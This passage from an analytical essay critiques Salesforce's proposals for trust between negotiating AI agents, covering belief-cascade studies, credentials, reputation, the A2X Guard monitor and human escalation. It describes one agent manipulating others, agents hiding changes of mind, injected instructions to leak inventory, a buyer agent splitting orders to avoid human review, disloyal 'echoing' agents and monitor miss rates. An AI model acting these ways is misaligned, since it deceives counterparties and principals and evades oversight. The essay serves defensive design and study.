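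The set-up favoured the persuader in other ways too. The persuader held the position with the most followers, and the researchers fixed its belief so that no other agent could change it. When it worked alone, the other agents' instructions ranged from having no strong opinion to strongly agreeing with it, so none started out opposed. On statements about cultural norms, which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 themselves leaned against, the average agent still ended below neutral. So the study shows that one agent can persuade the undecided and strengthen its supporters' agreement, which is less than the essay suggests.

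The persuader's message did matter. In a side test of 32 runs, the researchers replaced the opening post with its opposite and kept the same network. Average belief then fell instead of rising in three of the four combinations of model and setting.

### Whether persuaded agents persuade others

Agents that spread the persuader's position had usually moved towards it first. To see whether these agents then changed other agents' minds, the researchers counted how many posts each agent saw directly from a persuader and how many reached it through another agent. They then estimated how much an agent's belief changed with each additional post.

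With a single persuader, both estimates were close to zero, and their direction varied between models. The essay reports secondary persuasion in the same sentence as the single persuader, but repetition had no clear effect in the single-persuader runs.

The effect appears when two persuaders compete. Each post that an agent saw directly from the opposing persuader was associated with a drop in belief of 0.0037 to 0.0069, and each post relayed by another agent with a drop of 0.0004 to 0.0053. Over a whole run, the relayed posts add up to a shift of 0.015 to 0.053, compared with 0.22 to 0.32 for the direct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model in which a relayed post had as much effect as a direct one. Relays on the other side had a significant effect in only two of the four models.

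These are associations, because the researchers did not assign posts at random. An agent that is already changing its mind may follow different accounts and so see different posts. The estimates for direct posts held up under every statistical control. Those for relayed opposing posts lost significance when the researchers controlled for network and topic, but regained it when they also controlled for the agent's previous belief. Secondary persuasion is probably real, but on this evidence it is weak.

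Two more of the essay's figures need correcting or completing:

- Venkit and colleagues write that a second persuader caused "back and forth polarization" in 57.8% of GPT-4o agents, about three times the single-persuader rate. The figure covers agents that began neutral and changed direction at least twice, which is wavering, not a split into camps. Agents were also more likely to begin neutral when there were two persuaders, so part of the increase comes from the set-up. A better sign of a split is that 17.1% of GPT-4o agents moved into opposition.
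- They also write that fewer than 0.2% of messages admitted a change of mind. The study's figure is 0.18%, but it counts only outright reversals, and agents softened their position in another 12.4% of messages. Even candid agents would score low here, since each one wrote repeatedly and might announce a change only once. Still, a company that searched its logs for announced reversals would find very few.

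### From simulated networks to trade

A changed answer on a seven-point scale is weak evidence that an agent would change an order. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, had users try to persuade agents in the middle of a task, and found only weak and inconsistent effects on what the agents did next. The agents in *Belief Cascades* had no money, no tools and no principal, and they argued about public policy. All the agents in a run used the same model, whereas two companies may well use different ones. They also read a shared feed, while a shopper's agent and a retailer's agent exchange messages that other companies cannot see. *Belief Cascades* therefore gives little reason to think that an argument would spread from company to company.

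The study is more relevant to what happens inside a company after a sales pitch. A supplier's agent might persuade a manufacturer's purchasing agent, which then summarises the pitch for the agents that handle budgets and contracts. Those agents may trust a summary from inside the company more than they would the supplier. Venkit and colleagues warn of this danger when they write that an overly persuasive outside agent "will not stay contained". But the study put its lone persuader at the most-followed position in the network, and an outsider would normally enter at the edge.

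*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) offers some independent support. It found that groups of agents closely follow a social science model of opinion in which people partly keep their first view and partly move towards their neighbours' views. In such a group, an agent that never changes its view can draw more flexible agents towards it. A supplier's agent with fixed instructions to sell might have that advantage over a buyer's more agreeable team of agents.

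Savarese's essays cite no actual case of one company's agent manipulating another's, or of an error spreading between companies through their agents. The five-minute price, the billing query and the car dealers' pitches are all hypothetical.

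## The shared language, identity checks and human oversight he proposes

Savarese sets out his remedies in three overlapping lists. Salesforce's *Taming the ‘Agentic Wild West’* has four "pillars", *The A2A Semantic Layer* has six requirements and *The New AI Trust Architecture* has five. The table sorts the remedies by function.

| Function | Four pillars (mid-2025) | Six requirements (late 2025) | Five requirements (2026) |
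|---|---|---|---|
| Language and bargaining | Rules for managing conversations | Standard terms; methods for weighing trade-offs | None |
| Identity | Proof of identity; published abilities and limits | Tamper-proof credentials | Identity with a lasting reputation |
| Conduct | Governance | Live guardrails | Standards as well as rules; boundaries instead of scripts |
| Accountability | Logs, under governance | Decision logs | An accountable human and an audit trail |
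| Escalation | A detail of other pillars | Joint requests to humans | Escalation scaled to consequence |

Shared language is missing from the 2026 list, perhaps because Savarese thought engineers were already taking care of the protocols. His idea of trust also changed. In 2025 he expected cryptographic proof to spare companies the months or years that people need to build trust. By 2026 he wanted agents to earn a reputation over thousands of dealings, which brings back much of that delay.

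In a hypothetical purchase, a hotel group's agent wants 200 mattresses at about $300 each, or $60,000 in all. The manufacturer's agent can grant bulk discounts but must refer any order above $50,000 to a human, a limit taken from Savarese's example.

### Agreeing on what words mean

The manufacturer's agent writes that $300 is its "firm price". Savarese uses this phrase as an example of wording that may mean a final figure or an opening bid. If the hotel group's agent guesses wrong, it either overpays or haggles until the deal collapses.

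His remedy is the semantic layer. Specialists in law, finance, healthcare and commerce would write standard message forms that define an offer, a counteroffer and an agreement. The manufacturer's agent might then enter $300 in a price field and mark it as final or open.

This would prevent misunderstandings but not bluffs. An agent can mark a price as final and lower it an hour later, as human salespeople do. The label would be credible only if it had a consequence, such as a rule that refusing a final price ends the negotiation. Savarese also wants the layer to help agents find good trades, but his team's give-and-ask template failed to do this. A form with a field for the agent's role did cut echoing to 9%, so structure may do more to keep agents loyal than to help them bargain.

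His essays don't specify how the messages would work. Four researchers at the network equipment company Cisco go further. Fleming, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose an Agent Semantic Negotiation Layer, which would handle the mattress order in three steps:

1. The hotel group's agent lists the vocabularies it supports, with version numbers. The manufacturer's agent picks one, and the hotel group's agent locks it for the whole conversation.
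2. Software on each side fits what its agent wants to express into defined fields. If "double mattress" could mean two sizes, the software sends a structured query and gets back a list of options.
3. The receiving side checks every message against the locked vocabulary and rejects or queries any undefined term.

This layer covers meaning and its security, while Savarese's also includes decision logs and escalation. In the Cisco examples, a flight booking and trading partners coordinating their stock, both sides want to be understood. The security analysis is more relevant to rivals. An attacker could publish a doctored payment vocabulary that swaps sender and recipient, so Fleming and colleagues want trusted authorities to sign each vocabulary. They also say a valid field can hide an instruction to send an attacker the company's inventory list, and they describe detecting such instructions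 as an unsolved problem.

Somebody also has to write the first vocabularies and persuade competitors to adopt them. FIPA-ACL, an agent language from 2002, already had a slot for naming a shared vocabulary. Fleming and colleagues blame its failure on cumbersome formal languages and the lack of any way to reconcile different vocabularies. Savarese's standard forms could fail too if each industry, or each large software company, writes its own.

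### Who an agent is and what it may sign

Before it commits $60,000, the hotel group needs to know four separate things about the agent it is dealing with:

- whether it really belongs to the manufacturer
- whether it may commit the manufacturer to a sale of this size
- what outsiders vouch for, such as a fire-safety test of the mattresses
- how it has behaved in earlier deals

Savarese wants the A2A protocol's Agent Card to state an agent's limits, compliance and authority as well as its abilities, so the hotel group's agent would learn of the $50,000 limit before the talks began. That would save time, but it would also show the buyer how to avoid human oversight. The buyer could place two $30,000 orders, and the manufacturer would notice only if it added up orders from the same customer.

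Salesforce says it contributed the idea of the card. According to its *When Agents Speak the Same Language*, Google's product team adopted the concept and called it the "keystone" for discovering what agents can do. Savarese repeats the claim in his essays. None of these pieces quotes a statement by Google, so the claim rests on Salesforce's own account. In 2025 the proposed card carried compliance tags and a "Trust Score", and by 2026 it covered an agent's authority to make commitments for the party it represents. An agent presents its own card, so the reliability of any score on it depends on the body that calculated it.

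Verifiable credentials are meant to solve this problem. The issuer signs a statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the issuer signed it and that nobody has altered it since. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) describes a prototype that uses them. An industry working group had a fictional retailer's agent buy 100 tents, choosing among four fictional suppliers. The buyer's agent checked that each supplier's identifier led to a real key, that a trusted issuer had signed the supplier's credentials, and that one of these credentials allowed the supplier's agent to make commitments on its behalf. The supplier with the best advertised prices failed the checks, so the buyer's agent never contacted it.

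Savarese calls this part of his plan "Mathematically Proven Systems", which overstates what the mathematics can do. It can prove who signed a claim, but not that the claim is true. In one of his examples, a healthcare agent claims to comply with HIPAA. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces that law, has long told organisations that it does not endorse private certifications of compliance, so the agent has no official certificate to show. It could present a signed report from an auditor, but a hospital would still have to decide whether the auditor was competent and whether the company had changed its practices since. A credential works better for proving an agent's authority, because only the manufacturer can decide whether its agent may sell $60,000 of mattresses.

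### Reputation and the Clearing House

For an agent's past conduct, Savarese turns to banking history. At the London Bankers' Clearing House, clerks from competing banks met to exchange cheques and settle the differences. In their *Fortune* op-ed, Savarese and Niles argue as follows:

1. The banks were rivals that did not trust each other, and no single authority could enforce their agreements.
2. They behaved well anyway, because each took part under its own name, had a reputation to protect and faced expulsion from a system it could not do without.
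3. Companies whose agents negotiate are in the same position and need a similar system.

The history supports only part of this. Econlib's *Chapter XXI. The Clearing-House System*, a nineteenth-century account, confirms that the Clearing House was a private, voluntary association without legal status. But it did have its own authority, a committee that bankers formed in 1821 to oversee it, according to AIM25's *Committee of London Clearing Bankers*. It also arose from concern for safety rather than distrust between banks. Communications of the ACM traces it to about 1770, when clerks began meeting in a pub because walking through the City with bags of cash was dangerous. The banks' owners made the arrangement official in the early 1800s.

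Prompt payment, as well as reputation, protected the banks. The mathematician Charles Babbage wrote in 1832, as quoted by History of Information, that clerks from the banks that owed money paid an inspector in cash the same day, before the other banks collected. A bank that could not pay would have had trouble hiding it until the next morning. The hotel group might gain more from holding back payment until the mattresses arrive than from checking the manufacturer's score.

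The claim that no bank could do without access is wrong. The London and Westminster Bank opened in 1834 as a joint-stock (shareholder-owned) bank. According to The Spectator's *Original Members* (1929), the private bankers resented such powerful rivals and shut them out until 1854, when they had grown too strong to exclude. The magazine also gives thirty-one as the number of member banks in 1854, the same number Savarese and Niles give for 1832. The committee remained selective. Chest of Books' *Section XXXV Bankers Clearing House*, from an old banking manual, criticizes an "exclusive spirit" and reports that five of some seven later applicants, including three Scottish banks, had failed to get in. Savarese and Niles don't name any bank that the Clearing House expelled for cheating.

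The comparison with agents also has problems. The banks were few, well known and hard to replace. A company can copy an agent a thousand times, retire it overnight or give it a new model under the old name, so a record of 10,000 good deals may describe a program that no longer runs. Savarese and Niles recognise one difference, which is that an agent can reach different results from identical starting points, while a debt of £500 was always £500. They call this the "wriggling problem" and want companies to judge agents over thousands of dealings. The tent prototype supports this approach. In an early version without a competitive rival supplier, the buyer's agent paid its full $94 limit in 3 of 20 runs, a pattern that a single run could not have shown. But more runs of the old version do not show how an updated one will behave.

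*The New AI Trust Architecture* partly answers this by saying that an agent's credibility ultimately comes from its principal. A manufacturer can replace an agent more easily than it can shed its own name. But a reputation among trading partners reflects how honestly an agent deals with them, not how loyal it is to its principal, so an echoing agent that pays whatever sellers ask could earn excellent reviews.

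Tying reputation to the principal also gives established organisations what the essay calls "a real head start" over technically capable newcomers. Savarese treats this as a fact for companies to use, not a problem to solve. His employer, Salesforce, stands to benefit. In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, which makes customer service agents. In July, when Salesforce (2026) released new tools for retailers, its head of commerce software predicted that the winning brands would have Salesforce's Shopper Agent on their own sites. *The A2A Semantic Layer* tells business leaders to treat the subject as a choice of technology partner, "not an internal development project".

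The argument could still be right, since buyers do need some way to judge strangers, and credentials could help a small manufacturer that has passed an audit but has no track record. The conflict of interest matters more for two questions the essays leave open, which are who would keep the reputation records and who could exclude a company. The private bankers who ran the Clearing House used that power against their competitors for two decades.

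### Live checks on the conversation

Savarese wants live guardrails, automatic checks that catch manipulation and rule-breaking while the agents are still negotiating. These could flag a message from the hotel group's agent saying that a manager has approved a 20% discount and that the order must close tonight.

Salesforce's version is A2X Guard, which Joseph and colleagues announced on 3 December. It sits between visiting agents and a company's own systems. It evaluates each incoming message using the conversation so far and the company's policies, which staff write in plain English. It scores 17 risks, including data leaks and attempts to wear an agent down over several messages. It then passes the message, holds it for a human or blocks it, depending on thresholds the company chooses.

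In Salesforce's own test of 391 conversations, A2X Guard caught 75% of 1,608 policy violations and raised false alarms on about 2.3% of harmless messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in the same role, caught 79% but flagged a third of the harmless messages. A2X Guard is more practical, but it still missed about 400 violations. Violations were also unusually common in the test. If only 1 message in 100 broke a policy and the rates stayed the same, 10,000 messages would produce 75 correct alarms and about 228 false ones, so roughly three out of four alarms sent to a reviewer would be false.

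The guard also serves the interests of whoever installs it. The manufacturer would set the thresholds, and the hotel group would need its own protection against the manufacturer's agent. A shopper returning shoes probably would not have such protection.

Some behaviour is hard to write into a policy. Savarese and Niles distinguish rules, such as a ban on disclosing customer data, from standards, which call for judgement about when to concede or when a sales pitch becomes manipulation. They would give agents wide freedom within firm boundaries, as hospitals do with surgeons. The comparison leaves out that surgeons train for years and can lose their licences. The firm boundaries are easier to build. In the tent prototype, an automated test blocked the release of any software that let the buyer's private figures into an outgoing message. The test compared numerical values because the model had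 changed the format of the figures, once writing one as "9.168k".

### Records and accountable people

*The A2A Semantic Layer* proposes logging the concessions an agent considered, the trade-offs it weighed and the information it shared or withheld. A person could check a deal against these logs before it took effect. Savarese models the logs on the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out, which he says explains how they reached an answer.

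Such a record cannot guarantee that much. Agents rarely report that they have changed a decision, and Venkit and colleagues, Savarese among them, now write that auditing chat logs "is not enough". They advise companies to monitor what agents have read and to check the resulting decisions. In the mattress purchase, a useful log would record that the hotel group's agent aimed for $280, read the manufacturer's brochure and then accepted $300, whatever reason it gave.

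Each side also needs to be able to prove what the two agents agreed to. In the tent prototype, both companies kept signed records that would show any later edit. The matching offer and acceptance in those records established the deal without a shared database. The records prove the terms but don't show why an agent accepted them.

Savarese wants a human to answer for every consequential decision and expects companies to appoint "agent managers" with that duty. Anthony (2026), in *Identity security for AI agents*, reports from an industry conference that some companies are already assigning named human owners to their agents and giving the agents access only when a task needs it.

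Naming an owner for an agent establishes who is accountable within a company, but not which of two companies bears a loss. Savarese and Niles write that legal frameworks for trusted negotiation between agents do not exist, which goes too far for the United States. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows electronic agents to form a contract that no person has reviewed. It is still uncertain whether the hotel group could enforce a $60,000 sale that the manufacturer's agent had no authority to make, especially if the agent's card had stated the limit.

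### When agents must stop and ask

The manufacturer's agent has to involve a human at $60,000. Savarese and Niles leave open whether that should happen during the talks, at final approval or in a later audit. An audit could not enforce this limit, because the sale would already be binding. Final approval would enforce it, but a manager who sees only the finished deal may not realise what the agent gave away to get it.

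Savarese wants the threshold for human review to depend on a decision's consequences. Agents would handle routine decisions, while major contracts, compliance questions and large financial risks would go to a person. Each company would have to decide what counts as large. Price alone is a crude measure, since an order for $49,000 at a ruinous discount would pass. A price threshold can also make human review depend on chance. The tent prototype required human approval for payments above $9,100, which was close to the usual total. When language models did the bargaining, between 53% and 64% of runs stopped for a person and the others paid automatically.

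His most original proposal is that two opposed agents that are both stuck, for example over who pays for mattresses damaged in transit, send a single request for human help that presents both sides' views. He compares this to doctors giving a specialist the full patient history. But the doctors are all treating the same patient, while the hotel group and the manufacturer want different outcomes, and a full history would show the manufacturer the most the hotel group will pay. A workable request would probably need a shared statement of the dispute and a private note to each side's human. One agent might also claim to be stuck to gain time.

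### What exists in December 2026

Salesforce announced a product called Agent Identity on the same day as A2X Guard. Dotson (2026) writes in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* that it lets a company limit which Salesforce data an agent sees and which actions it takes. For example, an agent might draft an email but need a person's review before sending it. The manufacturer could use this to stop its agent from accepting the mattress order on its own. However, the controls Dotson describes apply to a company's own agents and data, and include no way for the hotel group to check what the manufacturer's agent may sign.

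A2X Guard handles agents from outside, but only to protect the company that runs it. Payment is another weak point. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks had not designed their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer.

The tent prototype comes closest to covering the whole sequence, from discovery and credentials through bargaining to payment. The working group released it as open source, but it is a demonstration with invented companies. The draft negotiation standard it uses carries a warning against use in real business. The prototype also has no reputation system, and Savarese and Niles wrote in March that nobody had built one for agents.
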